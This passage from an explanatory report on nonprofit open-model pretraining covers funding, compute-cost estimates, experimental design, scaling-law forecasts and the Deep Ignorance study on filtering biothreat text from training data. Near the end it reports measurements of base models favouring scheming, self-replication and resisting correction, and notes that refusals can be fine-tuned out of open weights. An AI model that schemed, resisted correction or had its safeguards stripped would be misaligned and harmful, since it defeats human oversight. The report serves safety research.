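| Following a change through reinforcement learning | Olmo 3 RL Zero | Requires a good deal of post-training compute |
| Studying experts and routers | Snowball | All 67 billion parameters have to fit in memory |
| Observing a large run without changing it | Marin 535B | No second run for comparison |

### Who pays, and for how long

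In 2026 Ai2 lost staff to Microsoft, and its funder changed direction. Both changes threaten pretraining, the work outsiders depend on most, because it requires a few people with rare experience and a large, steady budget. Without either, an organization can keep publishing research but may stop producing new base models. Five Olmo-core authors appear to have left, which suggests that this experience can be lost quickly.

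Ai2's answer rests largely on the Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure for Science project, or OMAI. Nvidia is providing $77 million of the project's $152 million, and the US National Science Foundation is providing the rest. Ai2 won the award in 2025, before the departures, and announced in May 2026 that a cluster of Nvidia B300 systems was running. Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team who had returned to lead Olmo research, said the plans included larger pretraining runs. The cluster must also support work on images, video and science, so the $152 million is not only for language models.

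In the same week as Olmicro, Ai2 released MolmoWeb 2, a set of agents that operate a web browser, with weights, data and code. Ai2 had added training examples in which the agent refuses harmful requests. Mynavi News' *Ai2、ブラウザ操作AI「MolmoWeb 2」公開* (2026) reports that the 27-billion-parameter version's refusal rate rose from 61.9% to 95.5%. Ai2 modeled some of the training examples on the test requests, so the rate may be lower for other kinds of harm. The 9-billion-parameter version's refusal rate fell from 93.7% to 88.9% after reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks, a drop that safety researchers can investigate with public data.

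That week's releases can also support a more pessimistic view. According to HeadTopics' *わずか40億パラメーターで100倍規模の大型AIモデルに匹敵する調査能力を備えた「DR Tulu 2」が登場*, Ai2 built DR Tulu 2, a research agent released the day after Olmicro, on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B. Using a stronger outside model is reasonable for research on reinforcement learning, but if it became normal practice, new nonprofit models would again depend on pretraining data that nobody outside Alibaba can inspect. Olmo Hybrid and Olmicro, the language models Ai2 trained from scratch in 2026, are both smaller than the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

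Nonprofits' funding sources are another reason to doubt that they can keep up. Google donated the TPUs for Marin's early models, and the Huang Foundation paid for the 535B run. Nvidia provides half of OMAI's funding, and Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* describes the company as one of the largest backers of open-weight start-ups. Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who trains models, so it has a commercial reason to want more people to train them. If that reason weakened, several supposedly separate projects would lose support at the same time. Marin also has a team of only ten, so losing one person to another job could set it back.

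There is more reason than a year ago to hope that fully open recipes will keep being produced. Marin grew from one full-time employee to ten and completed a run with twice the compute of its previous largest. Hall was ill or on holiday for much of the preparation, and the launch went ahead without him, which would have been impossible when he was the only full-time engineer. Public money supports Apertus and IFM, so the supply of open recipes doesn't depend entirely on American donors. Better methods also reduce the compute needed, as when Snowball beat Marin 32B with a tenth as much.

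Nonprofits can probably keep training useful models from scratch for as long as a few large donors remain interested, but they are unlikely to match the leading companies' largest runs. If Ai2 never trained another Olmo, outsiders could still use its existing data, code and checkpoints for the experiments they can afford. But those releases would have less in common with current models each year, as has happened with Pythia's, and fewer people would be around to explain why a run went wrong.

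## Working out what an experiment costs

Once a researcher has chosen a recipe, they can make a first estimate of the price from just the numbers of parameters and training tokens.

1. Multiply parameters by tokens by six to get the FLOP.
2. Divide by the FLOP one GPU performs in an hour, which is its peak rate times its utilization (the share of the peak that the run achieves) times 3,600 seconds. The result is the number of GPU-hours.
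3. Multiply by the price of a GPU-hour.

An H100's peak rate for 16-bit arithmetic is 989 trillion operations a second. At 40% utilization, one hour gives

989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.42 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

| Model | Tokens | FLOP | H100-hours | Cost at $2–3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 84 | $170–250 |
| 6.9B | 550 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 16,000 | $32,000–48,000 |
| 32B | 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 810,000 | $1.6–2.4 million |

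The largest model is 32 times the size of the smallest but takes almost 10,000 times as much compute to train, because it also trains on 300 times as many tokens.

### How close the estimate comes

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports about 15,632 H100-hours per run for models of the middle size, or five days on 128 GPUs. The table's estimate is close only because it assumes 40% utilization. The GPUs actually ran at 56% of their peak, but the software recomputed activations to save memory, which raised the work from six operations per parameter per token to about 8.3. The formula counts only the six, which makes the utilization 41%. Using 56% in the formula would have given 11,400 hours, which is 27% too low.

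The 15,632 hours come from the average speed of the runs, so they exclude time lost to crashes. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) gives about 20,000 H100-hours for a run of nearly the same size. That run's last training stage used longer passages, which may explain part of the difference.

For Olmo 3 32B, Ettinger and colleagues report that the main stage took 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and then 35 days on 1,024. That comes to 977,000 GPU-hours for 5.5 trillion tokens, compared with 740,000 from the formula. At the reported speed of 1,960 tokens a second per GPU, the stage would have taken 780,000 GPU-hours, so crashes, restarts and other interruptions used up about a fifth of the GPU time. The team puts the cost of the whole 56-day effort at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour for 1,024 GPUs throughout, although the first 9.5 days of pretraining used only half of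 them.

The formula is least accurate for small runs. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data, reports 233 GPU-hours for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 32 billion tokens, while the formula gives 135. Its 4-billion-parameter runs took 1,700 hours each, while the formula gives 1,350. The team used default code without special optimizations on GH200s, which have about the same peak rate as H100s. The large percentage error matters little for the 1-billion-parameter model, since 100 extra hours cost at most $300.

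Even a published utilization figure can mislead. Ettinger and colleagues report 43% for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, but its speed of 7,700 tokens a second works out to only about 33% by the six-operations rule. The reported figure probably also counts attention, which takes more work on Olmo 3's passages of 8,192 tokens. It is safer to time a few training steps and calculate from the speed:

GPU-hours = tokens ÷ (tokens per second per GPU × 3,600)

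At 7,700 tokens a second, 550 billion tokens take 19,800 GPU-hours.

A short test can also make the run cheaper. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) timed Pythia models on several types of GPU. With default settings, training took about six times as long as it would at the GPUs' peak rates. The best combination of settings, such as how to divide the model and whether to recompute activations, was on average 4.3 times faster than the default. Finding it took a few hours for each pairing of model and hardware.

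### What an H100-hour costs in late 2026

The $2–3 range is now somewhat optimistic for a team that rents for only a few weeks. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that on-demand capacity had sold out. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, published by the GPU marketplace Akash and last updated in November, puts most single-GPU prices between $2 and $7 and cites a median of about $3.39. Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA H100 Price Guide 2026* lists the company's own price as $3.49, with storage extra. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that Amazon charges $5.97 for capacity reserved and paid for in advance.

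The 16,000-hour run costs $54,000 at the median price and $95,000 at Amazon's. Some providers charge less than $2 an hour for GPUs that they can take back at any time, which suit small runs that save checkpoints often. A run on 128 GPUs also needs fast connections between machines, so the cheapest offers for single GPUs are a poor guide to its price.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives the cost of one successful run, and an experiment needs at least two arms. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a compute contract worth $476,000, enough for 10 to 15 full runs at $2–3 an hour. Tice and colleagues saved most of the cost of one arm by starting their baseline from the checkpoint that O'Brien's team had published. They still couldn't afford to repeat any run with a different random seed, so, as they acknowledge, they can't measure how much results would vary between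 runs that differ only in their seed.

Failed and exploratory runs can use more compute than the runs a paper reports. The experiments reported in *LinMix* took about 34,000 GPU-hours, and the whole project took about 51,000, or 1.5 times as much. For *DeepLoop* (2026), which developed a new model architecture, the reported language-model runs took 3,700 GPU-hours and unreported experiments took another 7,000, for a total of 2.9 times the reported figure. A team that changes only the data in a tested recipe should be closer to the lower ratio. Even 1.5 may be too low for a first project, because both ratios come from people who already knew how to run the code.

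Searching for good settings takes a lot of compute for large models. To choose a learning rate for one stage of Olmo 3 32B's post-training, Ettinger and colleagues tried four values in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. The search used about 37,000 GPU-hours, more than two complete runs of the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Smaller teams mostly avoid such searches by copying published settings.

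Preparing the data can also take more GPU time than its FLOP count would imply. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their most compute-intensive filter added 0.83% to the FLOP of a training run, but they report that filtering took a day and a half on 80 H100s. That is 2,880 GPU-hours, or 18% of the GPU-hours for one run. The keyword search ran on CPUs, and a small classifier probably used little of each GPU's capacity. At $2–3 per GPU-hour, the filtering cost $5,800–8,600. A team pays this once for each version of the filter, however many models it trains on the filtered data.

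Tice and colleagues used several language models to write about 11 billion tokens of synthetic text. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a 32-billion-parameter model would need 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP to write that much. Generation is usually less efficient than training, so we assume 10% GPU utilization, at which this would take about 2,000 H100-hours.

Post-training can be almost free or very expensive. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about 4 billion tokens, which would take 116 GPU-hours by the formula, and then did a short round of preference training. They didn't attempt reinforcement learning because they had put most of their compute into pretraining. The extra reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 Think took about 113,000 GPU-hours, which would have cost $226,000 even at $2 an hour. A small budget therefore limits how well a team can test whether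 an effect survives the kind of post-training that companies now use.

Evaluation costs less than training. Subtracting the training runs from the total reported in *LinMix* leaves roughly 2,000 GPU-hours, or about 7%. The share is larger for reasoning models because they generate long answers. Storage costs even less. A full checkpoint of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, including optimizer state, takes up about 97 gigabytes, so saving one every 2,000 steps of a 131,000-step run requires about 6.3 terabytes. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, that costs about $130 a month.

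People's time is harder to price, and papers rarely include it. In the survey behind *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), the median project had four contributors and lasted 123 days. Four people working full time for 123 days would put in about 16 person-months, but most researchers have other duties. If they spent half their time on the project, at a full cost of $10,000 per person-month, their time would cost about $80,000.

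### From one arm to a project

Suppose a team wants to test two versions of a data filter on the 6.9-billion-parameter model. It trains a baseline and one model for each filter, then repeats the baseline and the more promising filter with another seed. At $2.50 an hour, one run costs $40,000. The table uses the lower ratio for exploratory work and the estimates above for everything else:

| Item | H100-hours | Cost |
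|---|---|---|
| First arm | 16,000 | $40,000 |
| Two more arms | 32,000 | $80,000 |
| Two repeats with another seed | 32,000 | $80,000 |
| Exploratory and failed runs | 40,000 | $100,000 |
| Filtering and generating data | 5,000 | $12,500 |
| Simple post-training and evaluation | 6,000 | $15,000 |
| Storage for five months | – | $3,000 |
| Staff | – | $80,000 |
| Total | 131,000 | about $410,000 |

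The project costs about ten times as much as the single arm. At the median rental price of $3.39, the total would be about $527,000. The cost of the exploratory runs is the least certain, and a team could reduce it by doing most of them on a smaller model. Using another team's published baseline would save another $40,000, provided the team trains its own arms with the same code, data order and settings.

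### What academics have

The best-known figures on academic computing come from April 2024, when Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions. Typical respondents could use four GPUs for days at a time. Most (85%) had no budget for cloud computing, only 10% had access to H100s, and 41% had an institutional cluster that couldn't run one job across several machines. Only 17% pretrained models, all with fewer than 1 billion parameters. The survey was small, and because it spread by word of mouth and social media, people frustrated by a lack of GPUs may have been more likely to answer.

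The same team estimated how long such hardware would take to repeat the training of Pythia models, by timing a few steps with the best settings:

| Model | Days on 4 RTX 3090s | Days on 4 A100s | Days on 8 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Pythia 1B | 77 | 18 | 4 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 485 | 71 | 15 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,769 | 170 | 32 |

The RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, cost about $1,300 at the time, while an A100 cost $19,000. The paper's title refers to a choice between two ways to train Pythia 1B. Four H100s cost $130,000, including the rest of the machine, and take 8 days. Two RTX 3090s cost about $4,000 and take 108 days.

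Buying can be much cheaper than renting for a university that keeps its machines busy. Khandelwal and colleagues priced a machine with eight H100s at $250,000. Spread over five years, that is 71 cents per GPU-hour if the machine runs constantly, or $1.43 if it is idle half the time, before electricity and maintenance. But the 131,000-GPU-hour project above would take almost two years on that machine, even if it ran constantly.

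There is some newer evidence, but none of it replaces the survey. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examines the hardware reported in language-processing papers. Among the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count, 36% used one or two GPUs and 12% used nine or more. A100s were still the most common type. The median reported capacity rose from 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025. That equals four A100s, the same number of GPUs as in the 2024 survey. On that hardware at 40% utilization, the 1-billion-parameter run in the first table would take under three days, and the 6.9-billion-parameter run would take almost a year and a half. The papers include work from companies, and many required no pretraining, so the figures describe normal practice better than what academics could obtain.

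*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (November 2026) still relied on the 2024 survey for its figures on academic GPUs. It adds that national computing resources in the United States are concentrated in a few places. Researchers at R1 universities, those with the most research activity, used roughly three-quarters of the computing time from 2014 to 2023.

### With a free allocation

Time on a public supercomputer cuts the budget more than any other saving. In the project above, it would remove $327,500 of the $410,000, leaving mostly staff costs. Tice and colleagues did part of their work on one, the Isambard system at the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing. They also say open-source projects spared them from writing distributed training code and collecting web data, which reduces staff costs too.

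The team still has to estimate GPU-hours, because an allocation is a fixed number of them. A grant of 80,000 hours would cover the three arms and their share of the supporting work, but neither repeat. Crashes use up free hours too. At the rate seen in Olmo 3's main stage, they would use about 16,000 of the 80,000, enough for one whole arm. A sensible application therefore includes a margin of at least a quarter and a short benchmark on the machine itself, since a different type of GPU or slower connections can change the estimate considerably.

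## Designing the comparison and predicting larger runs from small ones

The $410,000 project trains the baseline model twice and the model with the better filter twice. Those runs are worth the money only if the filter is the sole difference between the two arms and the results differ by more than two identical runs would. Researchers usually also want to forecast results for models much larger than their own.

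### Keeping everything else the same

Suppose a filter removes 10% of a 20-billion-token dataset, and a researcher trains a 1-billion-parameter model on the remaining 18 billion tokens and a baseline on all 20 billion. The filtered model turns out worse at biology, as intended, but it also had 10% less training, which alone makes a model slightly worse at everything. The scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022 predicts that the missing tokens raise the loss by about 0.016. That is about ten times the standard deviation across identical runs of the record modded-nanogpt program, which was 0.0015, so the researcher could easily mistake the increase for a real effect of the filter.

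The learning rate schedule can make this worse. If it is set for 20 billion tokens and lowers the rate linearly to zero over the last fifth, the rate is still at half its peak when a run stops at 18 billion.

The filtered arm therefore needs replacement text, and the choice of text matters:

| What fills the gap | Remaining problem |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Less training, and possibly an unfinished schedule |
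| A second pass over some of the remaining text | The model reads a ninth of that text twice, which may increase memorization |
| New general web text | The model reads less science overall, so a low science score may have little to do with the filtered subject |
| New harmless text from the same field | Someone has to find enough of it, and the filter has to recognize it as harmless |

Harmless text from the same field is usually the best replacement for the removed documents. Each replacement should go where the removed document was and have about the same number of tokens, so that everything else stays in the same order. If the budget allows another arm, researchers can remove the same amount of randomly chosen biology text instead, to see how much of the damage comes from losing biology in general.

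Researchers should compare the arms on the same held-out text, because training loss depends on the data each model is trained on. Dial gives an example from Marin's two earlier mixture-of-experts runs. Snowball's data contained more code, which lowers the training loss, so its loss curve isn't directly comparable with that of the 129-billion-parameter model.

When only the data changes, both arms should use the same settings and initial weights. A new optimizer or objective is harder to test fairly, because its inventors tend to tune it more carefully than the baseline. According to arxiviq's summary of *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuning only the learning rate of the standard optimizer in a common GPT-3 recipe made training twice as fast. Many published improvements are no larger than that. The ranking of optimizers also changed several times during training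 as the learning rate fell, which is another reason to compare only finished runs.

### How much identical runs differ

A run's random seed usually determines both its initial weights and the order of its data. For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds each, making ten runs per size with the originals. Training was generally similar across seeds, but a few runs were outliers. One run per arm is therefore often representative, but a researcher who has only one can't tell whether it is an outlier. As far as we know, nobody has published a comparable set of repeats at 7 billion parameters.

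Models with similar scores on ordinary tests can have very different scores on unusual ones. In *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned the same language model 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on the standard test was always between 83.6% and 84.8%, but on sentence pairs that swapped the subject and the object, it ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The experiment used an older type of model and repeated only its fine-tuning, not its pretraining. The result is still a warning for safety research, because safety tests often put a model in situations unlike its training data.

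To judge a difference between two arms, a researcher compares it with its standard error:

standard error = standard deviation between seeds × √(2 ÷ runs per arm)

If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, an ordinary t-test requires these differences for significance at the 5% level:

| Runs per arm | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 points |
| 3 | 2.3 points |
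| 5 | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 0.9 points |

Two runs per arm are poor at detecting differences because they estimate the noise so poorly. If the researcher already knows the standard deviation from many repeats of a similar model, a single run per arm can detect a difference of 2.8 points. A small team may do better to measure the noise with ten runs of a small model than to repeat one run of a large model, although the noise may change with model size.

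If a filter lowers a model's score on dangerous biology by 15 points, the effect is easy to detect. Showing that the filter did no harm elsewhere is much harder. With two runs per arm, a real loss of 2 points in general ability would usually go undetected, so reporting "no significant difference" would be misleading.

### Choosing the tests before training

With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by naming one main test before training starts. They should also write down the number of seeds, the smallest effect that would matter, and what they will do with a run that crashes or spikes. A free, dated public file is enough to record these decisions.

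The plan should include at least one test that the intervention ought not to affect. If a filtered model loses 3 points on biology and 3 on history, the filter has probably made the whole model worse.

Publishing a plan or forecast in advance is called preregistration, and Marin does it for the loss of its large runs. Dial thinks preregistration is meaningful only if the team works hard on the forecast and chooses an architecture it trusts to scale predictably. A safety team could likewise preregister the effect it expects at the larger size and the test it will use.

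### Measuring models that can only guess

A model that guesses on a four-option test scores 25%. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of that score is 1.4 points, so small models of quite different quality can end up with the same result. Accuracy also counts only the model's top choice. Suppose two models answer the same question wrongly:

| | Probability of the correct answer | Probabilities of the wrong answers | Accuracy | Loss | Brier score |
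|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 15% | 35%, 25%, 25% | 0 | 1.90 | 0.97 |
| Model B | 22% | 30%, 24%, 24% | 0 | 1.51 | 0.81 |

The loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between all four probabilities and their targets, which are 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. Model B is closer to the right answer by both measures, although accuracy shows no difference.

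The format of the question matters too. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, compared three formats on MMLU, a large test of academic knowledge:

| Format | Share of variation explained by scale | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model sees the options and answers with a letter | 0.28 | 82.0% |
| Model doesn't see the options; the score uses the full text of each answer | 0.68 | 57.7% |
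| Model sees the options; the score uses the letter and the full text | 0.61 | 81.3% |

The third format is the best compromise, since it follows scale almost as closely as the second and costs almost no accuracy.

Marin reports that its models' accuracy and similar pass-or-fail scores stay near chance below about 10²¹ FLOP, even while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. The 1-billion-parameter run in the cost estimates uses about an eighth of that compute, so a team working at that scale should choose a continuous measure as its main test. But a lower loss on text about a dangerous subject doesn't necessarily mean that a model could give useful help with that subject.

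### Forecasting a large run

Scaling laws describe how loss falls as model size, data and compute grow. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, explains that the relationship follows a power law, which looks like a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. One common way to use it is the IsoFLOP method, which compares models trained with equal compute:

1. Choose several compute budgets, for example from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.
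2. At each budget, train models of different sizes. A larger model gets fewer tokens, so that 6 × parameters × tokens stays the same.
3. Plot loss against the logarithm of model size and fit a parabola. Its lowest point gives the best size for that budget.
4. Fit a curve through the lowest points: loss = E + a × compute^(−b). E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove.
5. Use the curve to forecast the loss of a larger run, and write the forecast down.
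6. Train the larger run and compare.

The grid has to include some models that are too large or too small for their number of training tokens, because fitting a parabola requires points on both sides of its minimum. One of Marin's models, for example, has 6.7 billion parameters but trained on only 7 billion tokens. The fit in step 3 can also be systematically biased, as Open Athena's paper *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* describes.

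Step 4 also needs more than two compute budgets. Suppose the best loss is 3.00 at 10¹⁹ FLOP and 2.70 at 10²⁰. If E is 1.8, the part of the loss above E falls by a quarter for each tenfold increase in compute, and the forecast for 10²³ is 2.18. If E is zero, the whole loss falls by a tenth each time, and the forecast is 1.97. Both curves fit the two small runs perfectly, so runs at other budgets are needed to tell which is right.

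Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, provide some reassurance for outsiders who train on far fewer tokens per parameter than commercial developers do. They trained 104 models on three datasets and added the ratio of tokens to parameters, M, to the formula:

loss = E + (a × M^b + c × M^(−b)) × compute^(−b)

"Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks" fitted a scaling law to five models with at most 411 million parameters, only one of which was trained on more than 20 tokens per parameter. The fit took about 100 A100 GPU-hours. The law accurately predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, or about 640 per parameter, a run that used 300 times as much compute as the fit.

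Predicting test scores took more work. Gadre and colleagues related the average error on 17 tests to the loss with a second curve:

error = e − k × exp(−g × loss)

Here e, k and g are constants fitted to the data. Fitting them took about 1,000 GPU-hours, and the forecast extrapolated only 20 times beyond the fitted range. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model, it was within 1 percentage point of the measured result. However, it covered only tests on which a 154-million-parameter model already beat chance by at least 10 points, and individual tests were harder to predict than the average. A safety experiment often depends on a single test, and often on one that small models fail.

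### Marin's Delphi suite and its forecasts

Delphi, which Marin released in 2026, is the most ambitious open test of this method. It consists of a rule for turning a compute budget into a model configuration, a set of models trained by that rule, and a scaling law fitted to the smaller models. The budgets range from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. At 40% utilization, the smallest run would take about 2 H100-hours and the largest about 70,000, which would cost $140,000–210,000 at $2–3 per H100-hour.

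Marin preregistered its forecast for the largest run, and the final loss came within 0.2% of it. Marin's *About Delphi* lists that run as a 25-billion-parameter model trained on 628 billion tokens. Marin says the forecast used 300 times less compute than the run. Marin seems to have based that ratio on only the largest compute budget in the fit, about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the small models together probably used more than 1/300 of the run's compute.

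The rule for settings is an important part of the method. If every model used the same learning rate, the large ones would do worse than they should, and the curve would bend for reasons unrelated to scale. Delphi's rule multiplies the learning rate by

(2.5 billion ÷ training tokens)^0.3

so a run ten times longer uses about half the rate, other things equal. All the models share an architecture and a mix of public web text, code and mathematics. The learning rate rises for the first 10% of training and falls to zero over the last 20%.

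Marin also forecasts accuracy on MMLU, programming problems and school maths. It first predicts a continuous measure from compute, then converts that into accuracy with an S-shaped curve fitted to other organizations' models. The conversion makes sense only if the relationship between probabilities and right answers is the same in those models as in Marin's, and an intervention might change that relationship.

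The mixture-of-experts run with 129 billion parameters was a harder test because the architecture was new to Marin. Liang (2026) reports a forecast loss of 2.252 in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*. The actual loss was slightly lower, and within 1% of the forecast according to Hall.

A 1% error in predicted loss is large when measured in compute. On the invented curve above, with E at 1.8, lowering the loss by 1% at 10²³ FLOP takes about 60% more compute, while lowering it by 0.2% takes about 10% more. Researchers could therefore detect a fairly small change in the recipe using Delphi's forecast, but not using the mixture-of-experts forecast.

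Long forecasts also depend heavily on the largest runs in the fit. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a web page that applies the method to midtraining, lets readers remove those runs. Removing the largest of the small runs worsens the predictions at 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP, and removing more makes the fit fail.

### Whether small runs pick the right dataset

Delphi predicted the loss of one recipe, but a researcher comparing data filters wants to know which of two datasets will produce the better large model. The difference between the two models may be smaller than the forecast's error.

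Ai2's *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the better of two datasets in a small model is also the better one in a larger model. The team trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on 25 different datasets, with up to 100 billion tokens and three seeds. Results at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better dataset at 1 billion for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

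The team also tried eight ways of extrapolating from several sizes. None led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at one small size. Continuous measures helped a good deal. With them, small runs using 0.01% of the compute predicted more than 80% of decisions on MMLU and several other tests, including two programming tests.

This is encouraging for choosing among filters, but one wrong answer in five is too many if the conclusion depends on a single pair. The larger models were only about seven times the size of the 150-million-parameter ones, and advantages can shrink over such a range. In the optimizer study that arxiviq summarizes, the best alternatives were about 1.4 times as fast as the standard optimizer at 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

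### From loss to safety properties

The evidence so far concerns loss and general ability. Held and colleagues provide some of the little evidence on safety. They trained 255 models with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP each, 85 on each of three datasets, and measured how the gap between two kinds of test changes with compute:

error on test A ÷ error on test B = g × compute^d

The gap closes as models grow if d is negative and widens if d is positive. They interpret d only when its sign is statistically significant.

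Gaps between academic subjects mostly closed with scale. In models trained on the Common Pile, the humanities were 29% behind science and technical subjects at 10¹⁸ FLOP and within 5% at 10²⁰. Gaps between regional varieties of English changed less consistently. Relative to American English, Canadian English improved with scale, while Nigerian and Sri Lankan English fell further behind. On the Common Pile, Singaporean English was worse than Nigerian English at first but overtook it at 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A side effect measured at only one size could therefore disappear or become much worse in a larger model.

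For safety, Held and colleagues used 154 sets of questions about risky AI behaviors and measured the probability that a model gave to the risky answers. Answers favoring self-improvement, influence and self-replication became more likely with compute. Those favoring scheming and incorrigibility (resisting correction) did not:

| Training data | Scheming, change per tenfold compute | Incorrigibility, change per tenfold compute |
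|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | 0.00 points | −0.03 points |
| DCLM | −0.06 points | −0.29 points |
| Nemotron-CC | +0.02 points | −0.39 points |

These numbers offer little reassurance, because the changes are tiny and the largest models used about a thousandth of the compute of Delphi's largest. They were also base models, and assigning a high probability to a statement isn't itself risky behavior. Post-training could change the trend, but Held and colleagues leave testing that to future work. Still, the experiment shows that outsiders can measure a safety-related trend across model sizes.

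*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 92 published base models and found that scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, seemed to fall with scale before rising again. Extrapolating from the small models would therefore predict the wrong direction for larger ones. Adding details of the data and architecture to model size and token count improved predictions by 3% to 28% across 12 tests. Models trained on more web text tended to be less truthful. The models differ in many ways at once, so the study can suggest causes but can't establish them.

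The case for extrapolating from small runs is strongest when the safety property is closely related to loss, such as knowledge of a subject that a filter removes. The case is weak for an assistant's behavior after post-training, and small runs provide no trend to extrapolate for behaviors that appear only in highly capable models.

A team testing a filter can adapt the ratio used by Held and colleagues, dividing the filtered model's loss on the removed subject by the baseline's. Suppose the ratio is 1.10 at 10¹⁹ FLOP and 1.12 at 10²⁰. If the trend continues, it will be about 1.18 at 10²³, so the filter's effect grows with scale. But extrapolating that far from two points multiplies the uncertainty by five. If each ratio is uncertain by 0.5%, the forecast is uncertain by 2.5%, and if each is uncertain by 2%, the team can't tell whether the effect will grow or shrink. Testing more compute budgets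 and running more seeds both reduce this uncertainty. The team should also vary the size of the model, because Held and colleagues found that training a small model on more text left the gaps between varieties of English almost unchanged.

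## Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Developers mostly keep a model from helping with weapons by teaching it to refuse. But the knowledge stays in the weights, and anyone who can download them can remove the refusals with a little fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested the hypothesis that a model trained without hazardous text would be of little use to an attacker, even if it refused nothing.

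Few public tests of this idea exist. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a co-author of the study, says the large companies could easily run such tests but reveal little about their pretraining, partly for competitive reasons and partly because of copyright. OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data for an open-weight model, but has not said how much text it removed or what difference this made.

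EleutherAI carried out the study with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the University of Oxford. O'Brien and colleagues released it in August 2025 and published it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

### A keyword list and a classifier

The team didn't work with real weapons knowledge. They used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Its makers also supply 24,453 papers on the same subjects and 66,360 on general biology. O'Brien and colleagues used these papers to build a filter with two steps:

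1. A program searches every document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had picked out of the threat-related papers. Documents with fewer than two of the terms go straight into the training data.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and discards those that score above a threshold.

A stricter version skips the second step and discards every document with two or more terms. It removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage and 9.36% from midtraining. With the classifier, the share removed from midtraining fell to 4.96%. With a much higher threshold, the filter removed only 0.94% from the main stage and 2.02% from midtraining.

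On a labelled test collection, the keyword list flagged 98% of the threat-related documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were threat-related. The strict filter therefore removes a good deal of harmless biology.

The models have 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture as Pythia. They trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, which included many academic papers. The team chose this length so that the unfiltered model would reach 50% on WMDP-Bio, well above guessing. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered models trained on a little of their text twice. When the team used the classifier in midtraining, they replaced the discarded documents with others that contained blocked terms but had passed the classifier, which kept the amount of science about the same.

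The team released 18 models:

| Type | Number |
|---|---|
| Fully trained, unfiltered | 1 |
| Fully trained, with different combinations of filters | 5 |
| Checkpoints from just before midtraining | 4 |
| Filtered or unfiltered models with an added post-training safeguard | 6 |
| Filtered models with false biology added in midtraining | 2 |

They also released the code and the training data, but not the documents they had removed.

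### Scores with and without the filter

A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest answer. The team therefore dropped 405 questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which the model doesn't see the options and the score depends on which answer it assigns the highest probability. Guessing gives 25% on both versions.

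In this table, "strict" means keywords only and "lenient" means keywords followed by the classifier. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The average also includes HellaSwag and PIQA, a test of physical common sense.

| Main stage | Midtraining | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | MMLU | LAMBADA | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
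| No filter | No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 47.1% | 56.1% |
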